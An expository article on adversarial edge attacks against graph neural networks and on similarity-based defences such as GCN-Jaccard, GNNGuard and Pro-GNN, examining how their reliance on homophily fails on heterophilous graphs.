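# The homophily assumption in graph neural network defences, and how it fails on heterophilous graphs

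## Graph neural networks, attacks on edges, and measures of homophily

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by edges. The nodes might be scientific papers and the edges citations, or the nodes might be social media accounts and the edges friendships. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features, which for a paper could record the words it contains. In node classification, each node also belongs to one class, such as a research field. The model is trained using the known classes ("labels") of a few nodes and predicts the classes of the others.

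GNNs classify nodes well because they use information from each node's neighbours as well as the node itself, but this also makes them open to attack. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, showed that altering a few edges can make a GNN misclassify a chosen node. Many later defences rely on homophily, the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class, and treat edges between unlike nodes as suspect. This is reasonable for citation networks, since papers mostly cite their own field, but in other graphs genuine edges join unlike nodes too. Gong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Learning from Graphs with Heterophily*, give the example of social bots, which tend to connect to human users rather than other bots. Such graphs are heterophilous, and a defence designed for citation networks may not work on them.

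### One layer of message passing

Most GNNs work by message passing. Each layer replaces a node's current vector with a mixture of that vector and its neighbours' vectors, so after two layers information has travelled across two edges. The standard example is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, one layer of which is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

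$H^{(l)}$ has one row per node, and in the first layer it is the feature matrix $X$. $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix (1 where two nodes share an edge, 0 elsewhere) with 1s added on the diagonal, so that each node counts as its own neighbour. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry for node $u$ is $d_u+1$, where $d_u$ is the node's degree (its number of neighbours). $W^{(l)}$ contains the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Multiplying by $\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$, usually written $\hat A$, mixes each node's row with those of its neighbours, and the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ has weight $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$.

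If a node has three neighbours, and each of them also has three neighbours, every weight is $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 4}=1/4$ and the layer computes a plain average. This example ignores $W$ and $\sigma$ and uses a single feature, which is positive for class A and negative for class B. If the node's own value is 0.2 and its neighbours have 1, 0.8 and −0.4, the result is $(0.2+1+0.8-0.4)/4=0.4$, which indicates class A more strongly than the node's own value did.

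Now an attacker links the node to a new neighbour whose value is −1 and which previously had one neighbour. The node's own weight drops to 1/5 and that of each old neighbour to $1/\sqrt{20}\approx0.224$, while the new neighbour has the largest weight, $1/\sqrt{15}\approx0.258$. The result falls from 0.4 to about 0.09. Adding a second such neighbour lowers it to −0.15, on the side of class B, even though the attacker has not changed the node's own features.

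Two extra edges would have little effect on a node with a hundred neighbours. Experiments support this. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on undefended models across three citation networks, and the attacks fooled the models on only 5% to 28% of the highest-degree targets.

This averaging is a low-pass filter, which makes neighbouring nodes' values more alike. A high-pass filter makes them more different. The simplest one subtracts the neighbourhood average from the node's own value, which in the unattacked example gives $0.2-0.4=-0.2$. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (Luan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) writes the low-pass filter in matrix form as $\hat A$ and the high-pass filter as $I-\hat A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

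If one deletes $\hat A$ from a two-layer GCN, an ordinary neural network remains, a multilayer perceptron or MLP:

- GCN: $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W_0)\,W_1)$
- MLP: $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{ReLU}(X W_0)\,W_1)$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns the outputs into class probabilities. The MLP uses only each node's own features, so changes to edges cannot affect it, which makes it a useful baseline. If a GNN under attack scores below the MLP, ignoring the graph would have given better accuracy. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) reports such a case, in which changing 5% of the edges in the Citeseer citation network pushed a GCN below a simple classifier that used only node attributes. The MLP can also help identify a model that looks robust only because it makes little use of edges, since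 that model's accuracy on the clean graph should be close to the MLP's.

### How attackers change a graph

A structural attack adds or removes edges between existing nodes. An injection attack adds new nodes, with features and edges of the attacker's choosing, and leaves the existing nodes and edges unchanged. Injection is often easier in practice, since an attacker can open fake accounts without controlling anyone else's. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes one such method, NIPA, which adds isolated fake nodes and then uses reinforcement learning to choose their edges and labels step by step.

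Attackers also differ in whether they try to change the prediction for a particular node (a targeted attack) or lower accuracy over the whole graph (an untargeted attack).

Then there is the matter of timing. In an evasion attack the graph changes after training, and the model's weights stay as they were. In a poisoning attack it changes before training, so the model learns from corrupted data. Zügner and Günnemann write poisoning as a problem with two levels,

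$$\min_{\hat G}\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big).$$

In a poisoning attack, the attacker picks the altered graph $\hat G$ to minimise a loss $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}$ that is low when the model does badly, knowing that the defender will fit the weights $\theta$ to that same graph. Poisoning is harder to compute than evasion, but Zügner and colleagues consider it more realistic because node classification normally trains on the entire graph, including unlabelled nodes.

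The distinction can matter a great deal. Zügner and Günnemann altered a quarter of the edges in Cora-ML, another citation network. A GCN trained on the clean graph still reached 83% accuracy on the altered one, down from 85%. A GCN trained on the altered graph reached only 52%, even when tested on the clean graph. The attack therefore worked almost entirely by disrupting training. Attacks aimed at single nodes depend less on retraining. With one change per target, Ngo and colleagues measured an average misclassification rate for Nettack (described below) of 27.8% under evasion and 32.5% under poisoning.

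Every attack has a budget $\Delta$, a cap on the number of changes. For edges, the condition is $\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta$, where $A$ and $A'$ are the adjacency matrices before and after the attack. Budgets vary so much between papers that accuracy under attack means little unless the budget is also given. Ngo and colleagues allow one to five changes per target. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) allows a targeted attack as many changes as the target has neighbours, and an untargeted attack a number of changes equal to 20% of the graph's edges, which is about a thousand in the Cora citation network.

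The attacker seldom knows the exact model. Attacks are therefore usually "grey-box", meaning that the attacker knows the graph and the training labels, trains a surrogate model, optimises the changes against it, and relies on the damage carrying over to the real target. A common surrogate is a two-layer GCN without its inner non-linearity, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2XW)$. Because this surrogate contains no defence, the attack is a fairly weak test of a defended model. An adaptive attack, optimised against the particular defence in place, is a stronger test.

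Four attacks recur in this literature:

- Nettack, from Zügner and colleagues, is targeted and repeatedly makes the change that most hurts the surrogate's prediction for the chosen node.
- Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, is untargeted poisoning: it differentiates through the surrogate's whole training run to find which edge to flip next.
- MinMax, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, alternates between refitting the model and improving the edge changes, treating each change as a number between 0 and 1 until a final sampling step.
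- DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally") randomly removes edges within classes and adds edges between classes, using the true labels and no model at all.

*Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016) proposed DICE as advice for groups that want to escape community-detection software. DICE is weak as an attack on graph neural networks. With 5% of edges changed in Cora-ML, it raised a GCN's error from 16.6% to 18.0%, while Metattack raised it to 24.5%.

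### The homophily ratio and what counts as low

The homophily ratio $h$ is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class:

$$h=\frac{|\{(u,v)\in E : y_u=y_v\}|}{|E|},$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $y_u$ the class of node $u$. The number needs a reference point. If edges ignored class altogether and the classes were of equal size, $h$ would be about 1 divided by the number of classes. Zhu and colleagues accordingly call a graph homophilous when $h$ is well above that value, heterophilous when it is well below, and weakly heterophilous when it is near.

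Papers commonly list both FB100 and Snap Patents as heterophilous, but only Snap Patents has fewer same-class edges than random wiring would give. FB100, a Facebook friendship network with two classes, has $h=0.531$, just above the random value of 0.5. Snap Patents, a patent citation network with five classes, has $h=0.134$, below the random value of 0.2.

Unequal classes distort the picture further. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, point to a two-class dataset called questions, whose $h$ of 0.84 looks like strong homophily. They recommend adjusted homophily, which subtracts what chance would produce and rescales:

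$$h_{\mathrm{adj}}=\frac{h-\sum_k \bar p(k)^2}{1-\sum_k \bar p(k)^2}.$$

Here $\bar p(k)$ is the share of all edge ends that fall in class $k$. A perfectly homophilous graph scores 1 and a randomly wired one scores about 0. The questions dataset scores 0.02. The two figures for this dataset imply that roughly 91% of edge ends lie in the larger class, so most edges join same-class nodes because few edge ends lie in the smaller class. For FB100 and Snap Patents the formula gives about 0.06 and −0.08, if we assume that edge ends are spread evenly over the classes.

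Adjusted homophily also has a flaw, which is that its minimum depends on the number of classes. A graph with no same-class edges scores −1 if it has two balanced classes but −0.25 if it has five. Adjusted homophily also doesn't measure whether neighbours are useful. *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026) reports it only as a description of structure, which seems right, since edges between classes can also carry information about a node's class. Most work on robustness reports plain $h$, which is adequate if the value expected by chance is reported with it.

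All of these measures use labels, but a defender mostly has features. In the usual experimental split, only 10% of nodes have known labels during training, so with randomly chosen nodes about one edge in a hundred has a known label at both ends. For Cora, that is some 50 of 5,069 edges. The defender therefore usually cannot check directly whether an edge crosses classes and has to compare the features of its two ends instead. However, Platonov and colleagues note that a graph may be heterophilous in its labels and homophilous in its features, or the reverse. The theorems of Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each node's features are a blurred copy of its label, so their results about cross-class edges do not necessarily apply to edges that a defender could recognise.

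### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from eight graphs. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks. Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of linked Wikipedia articles, grouped into five classes by monthly traffic. Texas is a set of web pages from a university computer science department, with classes such as "student" and "course". The figures for Chameleon, Squirrel and Texas come from *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* (2021), and the rest are from Zhu and colleagues.

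| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | 1 / classes | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.804 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.736 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.802 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | 5 | 0.20 | about 0.23 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | 5 | 0.20 | about 0.22 |
| Texas | 183 | 309 | 5 | 0.20 | about 0.06 |
| FB100 | 2,032 | 78,733 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.531 |
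| Snap Patents | 4,562 | 12,103 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.134 |

The node counts listed for Cora and Citeseer cover only the largest connected component of each graph. The full versions, with 2,708 and 3,327 nodes, are also used. Snap Patents is a sample that Zhu and colleagues drew from a much larger graph to keep computation manageable.

The three approximate values of $h$ correct those in the 2021 paper, which gives 0.41 for Texas, 0.28 for Chameleon and 0.24 for Squirrel. The paper's values appear to count a link from every node to itself as a same-class edge. Texas has 309 edges and would have 183 self-links, and 41% of that total of 492 is about 202. Removing the self-links leaves 19 same-class edges out of 309, or 6%. In a graph this small, counting self-links makes strong heterophily look like homophily.

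By the corrected values, Chameleon and Squirrel are close to randomly wired, though the literature routinely classes them as heterophilous. Duplicate nodes are a worse defect in both datasets. In *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found that 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277 nodes and 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 have the same links and traffic figure as another node. Duplicates appear in both the training and test sets, so a model can succeed by matching link patterns. GraphSAGE, a standard GNN, correctly classified 75% of Chameleon's duplicates but only 46% of its other nodes.

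Texas is clearly heterophilous, but one of its five classes has a single member, and an MLP, which ignores edges, reaches 92% accuracy on it in the 2021 paper's tests. A defence that discarded every edge could therefore still score very well on Texas. Snap Patents is the best of the eight datasets for testing strong heterophily, but it is only one sampled graph.

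## Why defences delete edges between dissimilar nodes

Similarity-based defences delete edges between nodes with very different features, or reduce their weight. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed an early version in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* after examining how existing attacks changed citation networks. The attacks added edges more often than they removed them, and they tended to link the target to nodes with different features and a different class. In one case, Nettack attacked a Cora-ML paper with three neighbours. It removed the edge to a paper that shared some of the target's keywords and added edges to two papers that shared none.

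Wu and colleagues first tried to defend a GCN by letting it learn a weight for every edge during training. After an attack, the GCN had misclassified one node with confidence 0.998. When retrained with learned edge weights, it classified the node correctly with confidence 0.912, and it had learned low weights for most of the edges between papers with no common keywords. They reasoned that deleting those edges before training might work just as well and would add no parameters.

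### The argument in four premises

The step from that observation to a general defence needs four premises:

1. Damaging changes to a graph join nodes of different classes.
2. A difference of class shows in the nodes' features.
3. Genuine edges between dissimilar nodes are few or worthless, so losing them costs little.
4. The attacker does not adapt by choosing neighbours that resemble the target.

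If damaging edges cross classes and classes differ in their features, then a filter that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes will catch the attacker's edges. But many genuine edges may also join dissimilar nodes, so the filter could catch every adversarial edge and still ruin the classifier by deleting thousands of genuine ones. Only premise 3 rules that out, so any claim that a defence is harmless on a clean graph depends on it. Any claim that the defence will keep working once attackers know about it depends on premise 4.

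Homophily supports premises 1 and 3. When most genuine edges stay within a class, a cross-class edge is unusual and misleads a model that has learned to average over neighbours. On a heterophilous graph, neither can be assumed. A defender that detected cross-class edges perfectly and deleted them all would remove about 20% of the genuine edges on Cora, where $h$ is 0.804, and about 87% on Snap Patents, where $h$ is 0.134.

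Wu and colleagues acknowledged that a clean graph may contain a few edges between very dissimilar nodes. They found that removing these edges "does little harm" to predictions and sometimes improves them, which they attributed to very different neighbours blurring a node's representation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, however, warns that cleaning a graph before training could remove normal edges by mistake, and *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) raises a similar worry about defences that discard adversarial components in general.

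The premise about adaptation is weak for a different reason, unrelated to the graph. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) describe how researchers commonly design defences. They find a property that separates clean edges from adversarial ones, often by studying a single attack such as Nettack, and then filter on it. An attacker can respond by considering only edges that pass the filter. For example, Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted Nettack to the defence of Wu and colleagues simply by making it skip edges that the defence would delete.

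### Three ways to penalise dissimilar edges

The defence of Wu and colleagues, usually called GCN-Jaccard, applies to nodes with binary features, such as a list of which words a paper contains. It scores each edge by the Jaccard similarity of its two ends,

$$J_{uv}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ is the number of words that both papers contain, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ are the numbers that only $u$ or only $v$ contains. Words missing from both papers do not count. This is sensible, because Cora's vocabulary has 1,433 words and any two papers lack most of them. Wu and colleagues delete every edge with $J_{uv}=0$ and then train an ordinary GCN on what remains.

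Suppose the target is a paper on neural networks. It has four genuine neighbours from the same field, and an attacker has linked it to a paper on genetic algorithms. A simple model scores each paper by adding one point for every word typical of neural networks (here "neuron", "perceptron" and "backpropagation") and subtracting one for every word typical of genetic algorithms. It then averages the scores of the target and its neighbours, and classifies the target as "neural networks" if the average is positive.

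| Paper | Keywords | Points | Jaccard score with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | neuron, training, error, data | 1 | |
| Genuine neighbour 1 | neuron, training, speed | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Genuine neighbour 2 | perceptron, error, noise | 1 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| Genuine neighbour 3 | backpropagation, training, error, data | 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Genuine neighbour 4 | neuron, memory | 1 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
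| Adversarial neighbour | crossover, mutation, chromosome, fitness, population, genome | −6 | 0/10 = 0 |

Before the attack, the average is 5/5 = 1. The extra edge lowers it to (5 − 6)/6 ≈ −0.17, so the model assigns the target to genetic algorithms. GCN-Jaccard deletes the only edge with a score of 0, which restores the average to 1 and the correct prediction.

The rescue would have failed if the attacker had picked a paper with the same six keywords plus "data". The score would have been 1/10, so the edge would have survived and the prediction would have stayed wrong. A higher threshold would delete this edge, but a threshold of 0.2 would also delete the second genuine neighbour. There is little room to raise the threshold on real data either. In the Cora-ML case above, the genuine edge that Nettack removed for being similar had a Jaccard score of only 0.113. *Graph Structure Learning for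 Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tuned GCN-Jaccard as a baseline using thresholds from 0.01 to 0.1. A threshold of 0.01 is in effect the original rule, since two papers that share a word can score below it only if they contain more than a hundred different words between them.

GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik (2020) introduced in *GNNGUARD*, makes the comparison inside the network instead of before training. In layer $k$ it computes the cosine similarity of the two nodes' current vectors,

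$$s^k_{uv}=\frac{h^k_u\cdot h^k_v}{\lVert h^k_u\rVert_2\,\lVert h^k_v\rVert_2}.$$

At the first layer these vectors are the raw features. At later layers they already contain information from neighbours. GNNGuard then turns the similarities into weights. If $N$ neighbours of $u$ have non-zero similarity to it, the node itself gets weight $1/(N+1)$ and the neighbours divide the rest in proportion to their similarity:

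$$\alpha^k_{uv}=\frac{s^k_{uv}}{\sum_{w}s^k_{uw}}\cdot\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

In the example, this weighting reduces the influence of the paper that GCN-Jaccard failed to filter out because it contained the word "data". That paper's cosine similarity to the target is about 0.19, against 0.29 to 0.75 for the genuine neighbours, so its weight falls from 1/6 to about 0.07. The weighted average is then about 0.49, on the correct side of the threshold.

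GNNGuard also prunes. It passes the pair $[\alpha^k_{uv},\alpha^k_{vu}]$ through a small learned function with outputs between 0 and 1, and sets the edge's weight to zero if the output is below a threshold, 0.5 in the experiments. (The two weights differ because each node divides by its own neighbours' total.) Since heavy pruning between one layer and the next can make training unstable, a "layer-wise memory" then blends the pruned weights $\hat\alpha$ with the previous layer's final weights,

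$$\omega^k_{uv}=\beta\,\omega^{k-1}_{uv}+(1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha^k_{uv},$$

with $\beta$ learned during training. Zhang and Zitnik measured what the parts contribute on ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network, using a GCN under Nettack. Accuracy on the attacked nodes was 23.5% without a defence, 35.0% with GNNGuard but no pruning, 40.5% with pruning but no memory, and 42.5% with everything.

According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the released code disables the paper's learned pruning and instead deletes every edge whose cosine similarity is below 0.1. This could completely change the outcome on a heterophilous graph. The weights $\alpha$ are relative, so a node whose four neighbours all have similarity 0.05 gives each of them a weight of 1/5, the same as if they all had similarity 0.9. The fixed cut-off deletes all four edges in the first case and none in the second.

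Jin and colleagues took a third approach, called Pro-GNN, which learns a new weighted adjacency matrix $S$ at the same time as the GCN. Homophily enters through one term of the training loss, a penalty on differences between connected nodes:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L X)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\lVert\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert^2 .$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$, $d_i$ its degree in the learned graph, and $\hat L$ the normalised Laplacian of $S$, a matrix that measures how much values vary across edges. The other terms make $S$ sparse, low-rank and close to the received graph $A$, and reward correct classification.

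Pro-GNN has no explicit similarity threshold, but $\lambda$ plays much the same role. Consider one edge with weight $s$ and squared feature difference $\delta$ (the squared norm in the formula). Suppose that only two forces act on it, the smoothness penalty and the term $\lVert A-S\rVert_F^2$ that holds $S$ near the received graph, and that degrees stay fixed. Each edge appears twice in a symmetric matrix, so its share of the loss is

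$$2(1-s)^2+\lambda\delta s .$$

The minimum is at $s=1-\lambda\delta/4$, or at zero if that is negative. With only these terms, Pro-GNN would reduce every edge's weight in proportion to $\delta$, the difference between its two nodes, and delete the edge once $\delta$ reached $4/\lambda$. The remaining terms in the full method can raise or lower the weight.

Jin and colleagues justify the penalty by pointing to social networks, linked web pages and citations, where neighbours tend to have similar features. Web pages are an awkward example because only 6% of the links in the Texas dataset join pages of the same class. The linked pages may still contain similar words, but if so, feature similarity is a poor indicator of class.

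Robust aggregators rely on a weaker version of the argument. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) introduces the Soft Medoid, which gives low weight to inputs that are far from the rest of the neighbourhood. An attacker can distort its output only by a bounded amount as long as genuine inputs have more than half of the total weight. The Soft Medoid needs most of a node's neighbours to be genuine and the attacker's to stand out from them, but it does not need the neighbours to resemble the node.

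### Early results on citation networks

In the first tests of GCN-Jaccard, Wu and colleagues attacked 40 nodes in each of two citation networks with four methods. Without a defence, the GCN classified at most 5% of these nodes correctly. With GCN-Jaccard, it classified 60% to 77.5% correctly on Cora-ML and 77.5% to 82.5% on Citeseer. Average accuracy on the clean graphs barely changed, from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer, although these averages leave out runs with unusually low accuracy.

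Zhang and Zitnik reported even better results. They let Nettack make as many changes as the target node had neighbours, and they used a GCN as the base model. On Cora, accuracy on the attacked nodes was 25.0% with no defence, 52.5% with GCN-Jaccard and 70.5% with GNNGuard. On Citeseer, the figures were 17.5%, 43.5% and 72.0%.

GNNGuard describes its defence as restoring accuracy to the level before the attack, since a GCN scores 82.6% on clean Cora and 72.1% on clean Citeseer. But those figures cover the whole test set, and the attack targeted 40 nodes that the model had classified correctly beforehand. Accuracy on the targets was therefore 100% before the attack, and about three in ten on Cora were still misclassified with GNNGuard. The improvement over no defence is still large.

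One of their cases closely resembles the worked example. A paper on peer-to-peer networks had four citation links, all to papers in its own field, internet technology. Nettack added four links to dissimilar papers on artificial intelligence. Before the attack, GIN, another standard GNN, classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.536. After the attack, it classified the paper as artificial intelligence. With GNNGuard, it classified the paper correctly again, with a confidence of 0.489.

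Jin and colleagues tested untargeted poisoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent after Metattack changed a number of edges equal to 25% of the total. "No graph" is a GCN with all edges removed, which makes it an MLP.

| Dataset | GCN | No graph | GCN-Jaccard | Pro-GNN without smoothness | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 | 69.7 |
| Citeseer | 56.9 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 66.4 | 69.0 |
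| Pubmed | 75.5 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 86.7 | 86.8 |

GCN-Jaccard beats the undefended GCN on all three networks, but it never beats the model that ignores edges. Pro-GNN does beat that model. On Cora it needs the smoothness penalty to do so, which adds 13 points, although at a budget of 5% Pro-GNN was marginally better without the penalty (82.8% against 82.3%). On Pubmed the penalty makes almost no difference, so the gain comes from the other terms.

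These papers also support the claim that dissimilar edges are expendable, at least on homophilous graphs. Across five models and four such graphs, adding GNNGuard changed clean accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points in either direction, even though dissimilar edges are not rare. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Talos*, a later defence that also relies on homophily, count 548 linked pairs in Cora with a Jaccard score under 0.01, roughly a tenth of its edges. A GCN on Cora can apparently lose these edges without much effect, but this need not hold on other graphs.

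More recent tests confirm that deleting edges between dissimilar nodes works on citation networks against attacks that don't account for it. Ngo and colleagues allowed Nettack one change per target before training. Nettack fooled an undefended GCN on 33.5% of targets in Cora and 36.4% in Citeseer, but fooled GNNGuard on only 7.5% and 6.0%.

### The reviewers' objection to GNNGuard

When Zhang and Zitnik submitted *GNNGuard* (2020) to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, three of the four reviewers raised its dependence on homophily, the assumption that similar nodes link to each other. One thought the restriction was reasonable in practice and clearly stated. Another expected the method to do serious damage on tasks where other patterns matter, and noted that real graphs sometimes involve heterophily. The third called the assumption a "major concern".

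Zhang and Zitnik answered that the defence could compare nodes' structural roles instead of their features. A node's structural role is its position in the pattern of edges around it. Two managers in different departments might have little in common personally but each sit at the centre of a similar cluster of staff. The final paper describes this version of GNNGuard, which replaces the vectors in the cosine formula with graphlet degree vectors. Each vector contains 73 counts of how often a node appears in each position of various small subgraphs, such as triangles and stars.

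The test of the modified GNNGuard used synthetic graphs made by attaching small house-shaped subgraphs to a cycle. Each graph had 1,000 nodes, 3,200 edges and no node features, and each node's class was one of six structural roles. Under Nettack, a GCN's accuracy was 38.5% without a defence and 71.5% with the modified GNNGuard. The best of the other defences, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, reached 59.5%. GCN-Jaccard could not be used because there were no features to compare. With GIN as the base model, GNNGuard reached 77.5%.

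This shows that the method can work with a different measure of similarity, provided that the defender knows which measure to use. In these graphs the choice was easy, because the classes were structural roles by definition. Nodes with similar roles are therefore likely to share a class, so the defence still favours same-class edges but identifies them better. The experiment provides little evidence about a graph like Snap Patents, where most genuine edges cross classes and the classes are not defined by position. A defender who has only the attacked graph must also compute graphlet counts from edges that the attacker may have altered, whereas a structural attack leaves node features unchanged.

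The reviewer who raised the "major concern" was not fully persuaded, replied that structural similarity was "still some sort of assumption on the graph", and left the score unchanged. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, homophily was the main concern in the discussion, but some reviewers did not consider it a reason to reject the paper because the assumptions were clearly stated.

The reviewer who had accepted homophily as reasonable was more troubled by the lack of an adaptive attack, and suggested creating one by adding a term to Metattack's loss that favours edges between nodes with similar representations. The final paper's experiments use Nettack and Metattack in their standard forms.

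## Do damaging attacks always connect nodes of different classes?

Most of the evidence for premise 1, that damaging changes join nodes of different classes, comes from homophilous graphs. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, nonetheless describes attacks as concentrating on edges between dissimilar nodes, without limiting this to any kind of graph. The premise is less secure on heterophilous graphs. The theory allows exceptions, and in one experiment half of the attacker's edges joined nodes of the same class.

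### Why attackers add cross-class edges to homophilous graphs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, give a simple argument. Suppose a classifier assigns each node to the majority class among its neighbours, and its confidence is the majority's share of those neighbours. If a target has four neighbours of its own class and one of another class, the confidence is 4/5 = 0.8. An attacker who can make one change can lower the confidence to 4/6 ≈ 0.67 by adding a second neighbour of the other class, but only to 3/4 = 0.75 by removing a neighbour of the target's own class.

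The same holds for very small changes in edge weight, which matters because attacks such as Metattack rank edges by gradients. If the target has $n_1$ neighbours of its own class and $n_2$ of another, and the attacker changes one edge weight by $\delta$, then

$$p_{\text{add}}-p_{\text{remove}}=\frac{\delta\,(n_2-n_1+\delta)}{(n_1+n_2)^2-\delta^2},$$

where $p$ is the confidence after the change. This is negative for small $\delta$ whenever $n_1>n_2$, so adding a cross-class edge does more damage. The argument depends on the rule that neighbours vote for their own class. A GNN trained on a heterophilous graph may learn a different rule.

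Liu and colleagues tested their poisoning attack only on homophilous graphs. With a budget of 5% of the edges, it lowered $h$ from 0.744 to 0.702 on Cora and from 0.587 to 0.549 on Citeseer. Using the whole budget to add cross-class edges would lower $h$ on Cora only to 0.709, so the reported fall is slightly larger than the budget permits. The figures are therefore better evidence that the attack lowers $h$ than of how much it does so.

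The fall in homophily is also a poor measure of damage. In a second version of the attack, Liu and colleagues added a penalty that keeps $h$ close to its original value. On Cora, $h$ then fell by 0.017 instead of 0.042, but the attack still caused about two thirds of the accuracy loss of the unrestricted version. A GCN's accuracy dropped from 81.7% to 72.9% with the penalty and to 68.7% without it.

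### Two theorems about a single edge

Zhu and colleagues analysed what happens at any level of homophily. Their setting is an evasion attack that changes one edge near a target node. The model is a two-layer linear GNN, $\bar A^2XW$, in which each layer takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours. All nodes near the target have the same degree $d$. A share $h$ of each node's neighbours belongs to the node's own class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes. With $C$ classes, the features of node $v$ are

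$$x_v=p\cdot\mathrm{onehot}(y_v)+\frac{1-p}{C}\cdot\mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathrm{onehot}(y_v)$ is a vector with a 1 in the position of $v$'s class and 0s elsewhere, and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of 1s. The features therefore encode the class, blurred by an amount that depends on $p$.

The attacker links the target to a partner of degree $d_a$ (a "gambit node" in the paper). The partner then influences the target in two ways. Its own features enter the target's average in the first layer. In the second layer, the target also averages in the partner's first-layer vector, which already mixes the partner with its neighbours. Rearranging the expression in the proof, the sign of the combined effect depends on

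$$S=(C-1)(d+d_a+2)+d_a(d+1)(hC-1).$$

If $S$ is positive, a new edge does damage only when it connects the target to a node of a different class, and if $S$ is negative, only when it connects the target to a node of the same class. For edge removals, the two cases are swapped.

Theorem 1 follows almost immediately. When $h\ge 1/C$, the last term cannot be negative, so $S$ is positive whatever the degrees. Every damaging change to the target's own edges therefore either adds a cross-class edge or removes a same-class edge, and both lower homophily, though some changes that lower homophily do no damage. The theorem extends the same rule to changes one step further away, which do less damage than changes to the target's own edges.

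Theorem 2 adds the heterophilous case. When $h<1/C$ the last term of $S$ is negative, and it can outweigh the first if both degrees are high. If $d\le C-2$, this never happens, and only changes that lower homophily do damage. For a target of higher degree, the direction reverses when

$$d_a\ge\frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}\quad\text{and}\quad h<\frac{d_a(d-C+2)-(d+2)(C-1)}{(d+1)\,C\,d_a}.$$

With five classes and a target that has ten neighbours, the reversal requires a partner of degree at least 48/7 ≈ 6.9, so 7 or more. At degree 7, $h$ must be below 1/385, which means that almost no edges join nodes of the same class. At degree 20, the limit on $h$ rises to 92/1100 ≈ 0.084.

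The reversal happens because a well-connected node in a heterophilous graph stops resembling its own class once the model averages over its neighbours. Suppose $h=0$ and the attacker links the target to a same-class partner with 20 neighbours. In the partner's first-layer average, its own class has weight 1/21 and each of the other four classes has 5/21, a deficit of 4/21. This average contributes to the target with weight 1/11, which lowers the lead of the correct class by about 0.017. The partner's own features favour the correct class, but they reach the target with weight only (1/11)² ≈ 0.008, so the net loss is about 0.009. The correct class had a lead of only 0.019 on the clean graph, so an edge to a node of the same class removes about half of the lead.

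The same calculation for other partners gives the following losses:

| Partner's degree | Class of the partner that does damage | Loss of lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | different | 0.042 |
| 2 | different | 0.023 |
| 6 | different | 0.002 |
| 7 | same | 0.0003 |
| 20 | same | 0.009 |

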